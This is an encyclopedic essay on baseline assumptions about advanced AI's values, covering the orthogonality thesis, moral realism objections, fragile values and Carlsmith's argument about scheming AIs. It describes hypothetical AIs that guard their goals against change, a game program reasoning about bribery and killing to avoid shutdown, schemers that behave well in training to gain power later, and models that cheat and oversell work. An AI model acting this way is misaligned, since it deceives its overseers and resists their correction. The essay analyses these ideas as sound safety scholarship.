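# Baseline assumptions about the values of advanced AI

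## What is being assumed, and about what kind of system

Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a baseline assumption about what a very capable system would want if nobody took special care to shape its motives. Researchers adopt this baseline before looking at evidence on any particular system, and it affects how they interpret that evidence. Good behaviour looks reassuring to someone who expects decency but suspicious to someone who expects indifference. Two baselines have shaped the debate. One is that a capable AI efficiently pursues some goal, and that its intelligence doesn't limit what that goal might be. The other is that its motives come from human society, like those of people and, apparently, of today's language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

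Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, called the disagreement a culture clash. Pessimists expect powerful future AIs to be ruthless and to seek power. Optimists answer that people and language models can obviously behave otherwise, and they see the pessimists as theorists who have lost touch with the facts. The pessimists think this answer assumes that the future will be like the present. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, is a pessimist himself, but he is not satisfied with the usual explanations of why people are not always ruthless. His own explanation is that people innately find the approval of others rewarding, and he argues that the two camps are in effect making opposite predictions about whether future AI will have anything like this trait.

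### The two baselines

The optimiser baseline is the assumption that a highly capable AI pursues some goal efficiently, and that its capability does not make that goal more humane. The social baseline is the assumption that such an AI has motives and scruples acquired from human society.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the optimiser baseline in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and held that its designers would have to specify what it originally wanted. It might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist every attempt to change that goal.

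"Value-neutral" is a fair label for this picture if it refers to the system's intelligence. The system itself still has goals, and the paperclip maker pursues its goal relentlessly. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, prefers the word "efficiency" because "intelligence" carries too many other associations. This skill does not determine a system's goal, which could be caring for the sick or counting the grains of sand on a beach. The optimiser baseline therefore does not imply danger on its own, since a loyal servant fits it too. A pessimist needs further premises about which goals are likely and which steps would serve those goals.

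The debate often distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with another goal. For the paperclip maker, making paperclips is a final goal and getting steel wire is an instrumental one. A utility function, a term from economics and decision theory, assigns a score to every possible outcome so that an agent can choose the action with the best expected score. The paperclip maker's utility function would count paperclips.

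Human preferences are hard to reduce to a score. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who cares about sustainability, safety, beauty, price and much else. To score the options, the shopper would have to decide whether sustainability is three times as important as safety or one and a half times, and whether the scores add up or interact. Heylighen concludes that nobody could specify a complete utility function for decisions in the open world, because no physical computer could evaluate all the combinations.

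The optimiser baseline assumes both that capability leaves goals as they are and that the system efficiently pursues a goal at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that many arguments for AI risk take the second assumption for granted, often in the strong form that an artificial agent maximises expected utility. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary of the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival, uses a weaker form, calling a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. A horse plausibly has goals in some such sense but doesn't pursue them zealously. The same page adds that a horse is probably worth more to its owner than a version of it that zealously optimised for something, so commercial demand for useful agents isn't necessarily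 demand for optimisers.

*Culture in the Code* (2026) raises a different objection to the word "neutral". It argues that treating values as targets for optimisation already assumes a theory of what values are, one that Confucian, Ubuntu and Indigenous thinkers would not recognise as their own. This is a good reason to doubt that a single score can capture what people care about. But the optimiser baseline assumes only that a machine built to maximise a score would not become kinder as it became cleverer, and the objection gives no reason to doubt that.

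Heylighen has recently argued for the social baseline on the grounds that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge when they learn statistical patterns from text that people wrote. He therefore denies that intelligence and values are independent in such systems. His position is weaker than the social baseline in one respect, because he also holds that language models have no goals of their own and take their aims from users' prompts, so that human values serve as standards for a good answer. A system could apply those standards expertly without caring about anything, whereas the social baseline assumes it has motives.

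Someone can hold the social baseline and still fear advanced AI, because a social origin does not guarantee good conduct, as human history shows. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is an account of why AI assistants resemble people, written by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They expect dangerous behaviour in such assistants to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

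### How training could supply motives

Whether an AI has inherited anything from human society depends on how its developers built it. A modern language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict how a text, such as a news article or a forum discussion, continues. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each character wants and believes.

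Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. For instance, developers might show the model many users' questions and adjust it to make helpful, accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely.

Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. For example, a program that plays many games of chess comes to favour the moves that win. Developers use reinforcement learning within post-training, but it can also be used alone. Networks that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from any human games. Marks and colleagues accept that any agency such a network has does not come from human characters, because its training included none. The social baseline best suits systems pretrained on human text, while the optimiser baseline best suits systems trained from scratch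 by reinforcement learning.

### Three senses of "by default"

Both camps talk about what AI will be like "by default", and they do not always mean the same thing.

Sometimes the default is the typical member of a set of possible minds. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, where human minds form a small cluster and the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. If the default is a typical point in that space, then human-like motives are a rare exception. Bostrom claimed only that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, and he wrote that this does not settle how easily anyone could build them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for sliding from the claim that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motive to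 the much stronger claim that a well-disposed AI is extremely unlikely.

Another problem with typicality is that "typical" has no definite meaning until someone says how minds are picked. In Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an imaginary optimist says that a mind picked at random would surely not be a sociopath. Byrnes asks how one picks a random mind, given that minds do not appear out of nowhere. Pessimists who appeal to typical minds face the same question, because developers do not draw their systems from the set of all possible minds.

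More often the default is what present development would produce without new safety techniques. Karnofsky, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". The usage goes back at least to 2008, when Stephen Omohundro described certain AI drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Writers differ over which safety efforts the default includes. Byrnes excludes only techniques that nobody has yet invented, so his default includes any safety training that companies already know how to do. AI Impacts assumes that nobody takes any further special action against the risk, and explains that it does so to help people decide whether to act, not to predict that they won't.

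Writers who reach optimistic conclusions can use the term in the same sense. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the account by Marks and colleagues, describes human-like behaviour as the apparent default for AI assistants and adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. This conflicts with Byrnes less than it appears to, partly because it concerns different machines and partly because it concerns a different property, since human-like behaviour includes cheating and malice.

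"Default" can also mean the view that stands when neither side has proved its case. A default in this sense assigns the burden of proof in a debate rather than describing AI systems. Byrnes's imaginary optimist uses the word this way when he objects that nobody may declare an unprecedented belief the "default" and leave everyone else to refute it. Byrnes accepts that he must give positive reasons for his view, and argues that great capability has to come from a search for actions that bring about desired outcomes.

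The claim "advanced AI is dangerous by default" can be about the typical possible mind or about the systems companies are going to build, and it can be true of one but false of the other. If most highly capable minds that could exist would care nothing for people, but every company trains its systems on the conduct of decent human beings and the decency carries over, then the claim is true of the typical possible mind but false of present development. The reverse is true if most possible minds would be harmless, but the only design that can do the work customers will pay for is ruthless.

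The sentence can be reasonable as a rule about burden of proof whichever of these stories is correct. A government that thought disaster improbable might still require developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it, because a mistake could be irreversible. A person can therefore defend the rule without arguing that disaster is likely, and rejecting it because extraordinary predictions need evidence does not show that the systems will be safe.

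### Which systems

A baseline assumption can hold for one kind of AI and fail for another. Byrnes, for example, reaches different conclusions about three kinds. He sees language models showing some of the approval-minded behaviour of the people they imitate, but he declines to judge whether it will survive as the models grow more powerful. He thinks agents built mainly on reinforcement learning, the route that the researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton expect, will have no motive to seek approval unless programmers deliberately write one into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. He cannot see how to fit such a motive into the idealised utility maximisers of theory.

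Byrnes is worried about a kind of reinforcement-learning system, a "brain-like" design that does not yet exist. He compares inferring its character from that of language models, because both are AI, to inferring a frogfish's character from a human's, because both are animals. Much of the culture clash fades once this is clear. Byrnes has not argued that Claude is a sociopath, so an optimist who cites Claude's good manners has not answered him. He and the optimists still disagree about which kind of system will become superintelligent.

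Three cases need separate treatment: today's language-model agents, successors that have had far more reinforcement learning, and different designs that owe little or nothing to human text. Today's agents already combine training on human text with reinforcement learning. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers of all the major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The models' conduct is also mixed. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* presents both arguments that human data makes AI controllable and recent complaints that leading models cheat and oversell unfinished work. Either baseline can account for these faults, since an indifferent optimiser would cut corners when that was to its advantage, and people do the same.

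Bostrom allowed in 2012 that an AI made directly from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, might inherit the template's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence, though he warned that copying or later changes could easily corrupt them. A language model is trained on human text rather than copied from a brain, and the two camps disagree about, among other things, how much of human motivation it inherits that way.

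The hardest case is successor models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would give models more room to develop agency unlike that of any human character, perhaps most of all in work that no human does, such as running the equipment of hundreds of scattered factories at once. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, based on intuition rather than measurement, is that human character remained as good a guide to their models' behaviour as before. One reader of Byrnes's dialogue suggested that reinforcement learning on top of a language model might produce a system that plans for outcomes but still has human-like goals, because it started from imitating humans. Byrnes replied that the influence of pretraining would eventually disappear in a system that could go on making discoveries by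 itself for centuries.

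## The orthogonality thesis: can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The main philosophical support for the optimiser baseline is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

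Many people expect intelligence and goodness to go together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) describes an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), by the philosopher Leonard Dung, cites some historical support from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Fox and Shulman considered whether intelligence could bring kindness because kindness is advantageous, because a benevolent disposition endures, or because the system values human welfare for its own sake. They judged these reasons insufficient, or unlikely to hold unless designers deliberately prepared for them.

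### Beliefs, desires and reasons

Bostrom's case depends on his narrow notion of intelligence as means-end reasoning, or skill at finding ways to bring about a given result. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates how little this skill depends on the result. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The example makes it plausible that planning works equally well for a silly aim, but because these people would want paperclips only for the money, it leaves open whether an intelligent mind could want them for their own sake.

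To support the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom drew on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is good and still have no motive to do it. Philosophers dispute Hume's view, so Bostrom added ways the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. High intelligence might also not bring those particular beliefs, or a system might be built so differently from us that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Sketches like these are enough because the thesis is a claim about what is possible.

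Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that includes responding to good reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his preference and so would count as intelligent. This distinction makes the thesis easier to defend but also narrower, since someone can believe that a perfectly rational being would be good without contradicting the thesis.

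### Armstrong's construction arguments

In *General purpose intelligence* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued for the thesis by describing how someone could build minds that fit it. He was responding to the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who believe this to give positive arguments for it. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He set those aside, along with goals too complex for any agent to use, and defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

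Armstrong started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and assumed that anyone could insert any utility function into it. He later accepted a commenter's correction that AIXI as defined maximises only a reward signal arriving through its senses, and cannot straightforwardly maximise something in the outside world, such as the number of paperclips.

Suppose an agent with vast resources and some goal G, whether AIXI or another, tried to design a real-world machine that would pursue G efficiently. Anyone who denies the thesis must name a goal G for which this designer would fail, and for which a human society would also fail after a million years of trying. Armstrong thought these were extraordinary claims, and that the thesis could stand as a theoretical claim until someone defended them.

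He then considered machines of roughly human ability. Human goals already range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and a digital copy of a person's brain would presumably share that person's goals. Threats could extend this range. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming more or less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar threat into a system by adding a simple routine that checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the program when progress stops. The rest of the program would aim only to avoid punishment, but the system as a whole would competently pursue G.

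Superintelligent machines are harder to argue about, since the process that creates them might push their goals in some direction. Armstrong argued mainly against the convergence thesis, which holds that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Designers with an immoral aim would try to prevent this, so it would have to happen despite the efforts of people who expected it. He also imagined an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. A human-level AI with goal G could list possible actions, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and take the one that best served G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who thinks that is impossible must also think nobody could build an oracle.

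In the comments on the paper, one reader suggested how convergence might still happen. A machine may need philosophical ability, meaning skill at confusing problems that resist formal treatment, to improve itself beyond some point, and this ability may also lead any agent to settle on the same goal. Philosophers tend to dislike arbitrariness, and an ideal philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should fix an agent's goals when mathematical ability does not. Another commenter added that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent get what it wants, but giving up a goal because it is arbitrary does not. These are good replies, but the first reader objected only to Armstrong calling convergence "very unlikely", and nobody in the exchange knew enough about philosophical ability to justify a probability that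 low.

### Possible, uncorrelated, likely

Readers often confuse three claims. The first is that highly intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible. The second is that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated among the minds people would build, so knowing how intelligent a machine is would tell us nothing about its goals. The third is that a highly intelligent machine would probably have a harmful goal. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the first. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) attributes the confusion partly to the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated".

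Even if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, intelligence and goals may still be correlated. An adult of almost any height could in principle have feet of almost any size, yet tall people tend to have larger feet. A lack of correlation would not make harm likely either. If developers gave benevolent goals to nearly all their systems, regardless of intelligence, a system's intelligence would not help predict its goal, but nearly all the systems would be benevolent. People who infer that harm is likely usually imagine a goal drawn at random from an enormous range. That inference requires a probability distribution over goals, which the orthogonality thesis does not provide.

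The essay lists several reasons why intelligence and acceptable goals might go together in practice. Almost all developers want machines that are compatible with human life, and such machines may be about as easy to build as any others. The most practical route to advanced AI might be to copy evolved brains, which would also copy evolved motives. It may also be impossible to model social behaviour well without some genuine sense of social responsibility. The essay doesn't assign a probability to any of these.

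It also reports two informal polls about what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the result depended on the wording, so the polls are weak evidence of how common the mistake is. Byrnes, replying in the comments, doubted that many people treat the thesis as a complete argument for danger, and he bases his own pessimism on other arguments. He accepts something like a lack of correlation across all possible intelligent algorithms, but considers it much less likely that human programmers will produce a random goal.

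Arbital distinguishes a stronger form of the thesis, in which an intelligent agent with a given goal poses no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. This form concerns what such an agent would have to be like, and a particular training method might still produce some goals much more readily than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that strange combinations of goals and intelligence are logically possible but predicts that competition would favour some goals. In a setting where agents must survive and improve themselves, those that value intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world would have an advantage. If that is right, goals and intelligence are correlated, but this is not reassuring, because the essay expects the result to be neither human morality nor a drive to make paperclips. Bostrom thought that simple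 goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than human-like ones. That is also a prediction about the machines people might make, and it needs its own evidence.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the claim about possibility modestly, saying that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. The claim is still useful because it should make people less certain if they are sure that a superintelligence would be kind simply because it is superintelligent, though it gives those who already thought kindness only probable no reason to change their estimate.

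### Would a paperclip maximiser keep its goal?

The standard test case is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which in the usual story turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Many readers feel that such an intelligent machine would eventually notice how pointless this was.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) considers a machine that aims to maximize the number of paperclips and is prompted to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it has not yet changed its mind, it compares them by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more, so the machine keeps it.

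There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes serve its current goals by changing its final goals. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as large as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes promise-keeping one of its final goals so that others will trust it enough to trade.

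The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of the dispute.

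Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that means-end rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They reason that once the machine has dropped the paperclip goal, it is not neglecting the means to any goal it has. This is a serious objection to the claim that a rational agent must protect its goals, but a weaker one to Häggström's prediction about this machine. If the machine picks whichever option leads to the most paperclips, it will reject the change of goal when it compares the options, whether or not rationality requires it to. And even if an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational, that gives it no reason to adopt a kinder one.

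The thought experiment makes it believable that an intelligent agent could keep a worthless goal if it has one fixed goal and judges everything by it, but it gives no evidence that training would produce such an agent.

### The objection from moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks about them. If it is correct, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers truths of physics, and might then act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

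This argument has three premises: moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and an agent that sincerely judges that it ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third premise moral internalism. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that all three premises are true. He accepts that if they are, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably give up its goal.

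The premises have substantial support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The survey did not ask whether anyone can know moral truths, but few philosophers in current debates deny that people can.

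The premise about motivation is the weakest. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow that other motives can override the moral one, as a strong enough desire for paperclips would. Dung grants the strongest version for the sake of argument, that a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that even this does not make a superintelligence good.

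Dung's reason comes from an old puzzle about amoralists, people who understand morality very well and are unmoved by it. A professor of ethics, for example, might give excellent advice about right and wrong but have no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, because those would motivate him. Dung applies the same analysis to a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that the machine's declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, so such a machine could still exist and kill people.

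A realist can answer that such a machine fails to grasp some truths and so is less than superintelligent. But this gives up the original hope that ordinary intelligence is enough, since the realist must now show that nobody could build a powerful planner without that moral grasp. Bostrom had already allowed that, even if fully understanding moral facts always motivates, an agent could have impeccable means-end reasoning while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires, and its planning skill would make it dangerous.

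The optimist also needs the moral truth to favour human survival. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would convert matter into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine would leave the Milky Way to people and convert nearly everything else.

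Häggström concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it. If an AI's goal can change over time, the orthogonality thesis suggests that the AI could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order suggests that it would always settle on the same one. Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong, in which an AI might settle on one of a moderate number of goals, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to make sure that the AI started near a good one.

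### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence but deny that it can support a warning about human extinction. They reconstruct the standard argument as having two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They argue that the argument is invalid because its premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

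Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with game-playing programs. A chess program can be far better than any human player and threaten nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. They imagine a greatly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, that reasons this way and goes on to consider bribery and killing its opponents. They ask why the same program could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can reason far enough beyond the game to plan world domination, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could not go a little further and question its goal.

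Häggström answers that a program built to win at Go could consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad, and that nothing in the risk argument requires otherwise. Its conclusion depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of Go victories", the thought is false, and great intelligence will help the program avoid believing it. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the program can agree that the thought is true and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go, not to prevent suffering. Dung makes the same distinction, noting that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals and so allows a superintelligence to be the best moral philosopher in the world.

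This reply answers the charge of ambiguity, because a defender can mean general intelligence in both premises, including moral reasoning, as long as skill at moral reasoning does not bring a wish to act on it. But people, the only familiar example of general intelligence, do sometimes revise their goals after reflection and act on the new ones, which supports Müller and Cannon. Häggström attributes this to people's poor knowledge of what they ultimately want. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, or that people and AI systems differ in this respect. Either of them could be right, but they are explaining human behavior, and neither explanation establishes how an artificial general intelligence would treat its goals.

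### When a system learns knowledge and values together

All these arguments assume that a system's goal can stay fixed while its intelligence varies, but training may not work that way. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system with high general intelligence would usually respond to morality too, and nobody could easily remove this responsiveness without damaging the system's other abilities. Dung points out that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since an immoral superintelligence would be unlikely but still possible.

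Heylighen makes a similar claim about language models and concludes that the thesis "does not apply to them". He imagines asking a very intelligent model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. Even if the model knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, he argues, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in the text it learned from makes that a plausible next step. He adds that learned values are part of what makes these models intelligent, because they let a model go straight to steps people would find relevant and acceptable instead of searching through an unmanageable number of plans.

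Heylighen uses "values" to mean any systematic preference among options. His point about the number of possible plans supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A planner needs something to narrow its search, but the preferences that do this need not be moral. An experienced burglar, for example, ignores countless irrelevant options when looking over a house. Heylighen's stronger argument is that the preferences come from human writing, where most authors mix moral judgements with practical ones.

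Some recent evidence fits his view. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad gave a language model the badly specified goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it should not pursue this goal at all costs and brought up competing aims, such as saving lives and preventing suffering. Thorstad contrasts it with a simple agent trained on a game with keys and chests. That agent may come to collect keys for their own sake and ignore the chests, whereas any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

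*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) goes further. It reports that modern language models agree closely with people and very little with the machines of science fiction, and it presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that general intelligence seems to bring common sense with it. But it counts common sense among the things that the thesis separates from intelligence, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has common sense and could understand perfectly well that its makers wanted something else. Evidence that models understand human wishes therefore does not count against the thesis. Thorstad's example is only slightly stronger, because a model that declines in conversation to pursue a goal at all costs shows a little about how it acts as well as what it understands.

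Reinforcement learning gives the thesis more support. Designers choose a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour, and Dung notes that the same methods can produce great skill at maximising almost any reward function, including a pointless one. Game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because circling collected points. To the extent that the reward function determines a system's final goal, that goal is independent of the system's skill. Dung leaves open whether designers could also train the wide practical abilities of a superintelligence with almost any reward function. If only some reward functions can produce those abilities, the range of goals a superintelligence could have is narrower. He also doubts that the argument extends to systems trained in other ways, for which it is harder to say what would count as a final goal.

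The orthogonality thesis can therefore be true of which minds could exist and still be a poor guide to what a given training method will produce. In 2012, Armstrong thought that the thesis described people's ignorance as well as the range of possible minds, and that it would narrow as they learned how AI works in practice and what its designers wanted from it. By the eve of the first superintelligence, he wrote, it would "have pretty much collapsed" as a guide. The most likely result would then be a machine with either the goals its designers intended or specific goals that nobody wanted.

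## Counting possible goals: from what could exist to what is likely

Predicting what a superintelligence will be like from the orthogonality thesis requires a further premise about how common different goals are. The usual premise is that goals people would find acceptable make up a tiny part of all possible goals. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Complexity of value*, from an online forum where much of this debate took place, adds this premise briefly, arguing from the orthogonality thesis and the complexity of human values that a "random AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is very unlikely to maximise those values. The weak point is the word "random", which raises Byrnes's question of how one picks a random mind.

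### Complex and fragile values

"Complex" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* defines the complexity of value as the claim that a few simple rules can't sum up what people care about. It also defines the fragility of value, the claim that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. A small error can have a large effect, just as getting one digit of a friend's phone number wrong can connect the caller to a stranger.

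The best-known statement of this view is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential pessimist about AI. He claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a machine that has every human value except the desire for novelty might work out the single best experience and make everyone repeat it forever.

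The claim is about a machine that can rearrange the whole future and is inclined to pursue its goal as far as possible. People who only want a machine that defers to them, or that leaves them alive, do not have to specify everything they value. Some defenders of the counting approach accept this but reply that nobody has shown that training favours deference either.

A complex goal can still be learned. No short rule picks out all photographs of cats, yet neural networks learn to recognise cats from examples. If human values are complex, nobody will write them down in a few lines of code and a machine will not hit on them by luck, but a system trained on a great deal of evidence about them could still acquire them.

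### Carlsmith's argument about schemers

Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but factories build cars reliably. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this comparison, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel, to show why it proves little that desired outcomes are a small share of the possible ones. A counting argument also needs a reason to think the selection process won't produce them.

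*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument that tries to infer which goals are likely by counting the possible ones. The paper defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, meaning one run of a task. The model will score highly if it wants gold coins in that episode, the reward itself, or something so closely tied to the coins that pursuing it brings them in. All of these goals are fairly specific.

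A schemer's goal, by contrast, could be almost anything beyond the episode. A model that wants to fill the next century with paperclips might collect coins now so that training doesn't change its goal and its developers release it. If good behaviour does protect a model's goal in this way, many more possible schemers than non-schemers would score highly. According to the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer unless someone can give a reason why it won't.

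Carlsmith gives this argument some weight but does not rely on its strict form. Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to improve its score. The strict argument works if SGD is equally likely to arrive at any high-scoring model. Carlsmith doubts this, because schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect which model SGD reaches. He compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. The area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant.

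Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a lopsided count. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, and each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would be enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and a very large training run might contain more than a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the steps would help only if training favored non-schemers. He thinks it might, because a schemer has to use some of its thinking to plot.

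Carlsmith is persuaded by a version he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody has a strong account of why training would avoid it. The argument still depends partly on how many goals would lead to a given behaviour. A model might in principle behave well to win pay rises for the staff who built it, but Carlsmith gives that possibility no comparable weight because so few goals would lead a model to do this. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that it appeals to him partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

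Carlsmith put the overall chance of scheming at about 25%. His estimate was for a somewhat better-than-human model that coherently pursues goals, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks. He weighed several considerations together to reach it. The strict count, taken at face value, would have put the chance close to certainty.

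### The indifference principle

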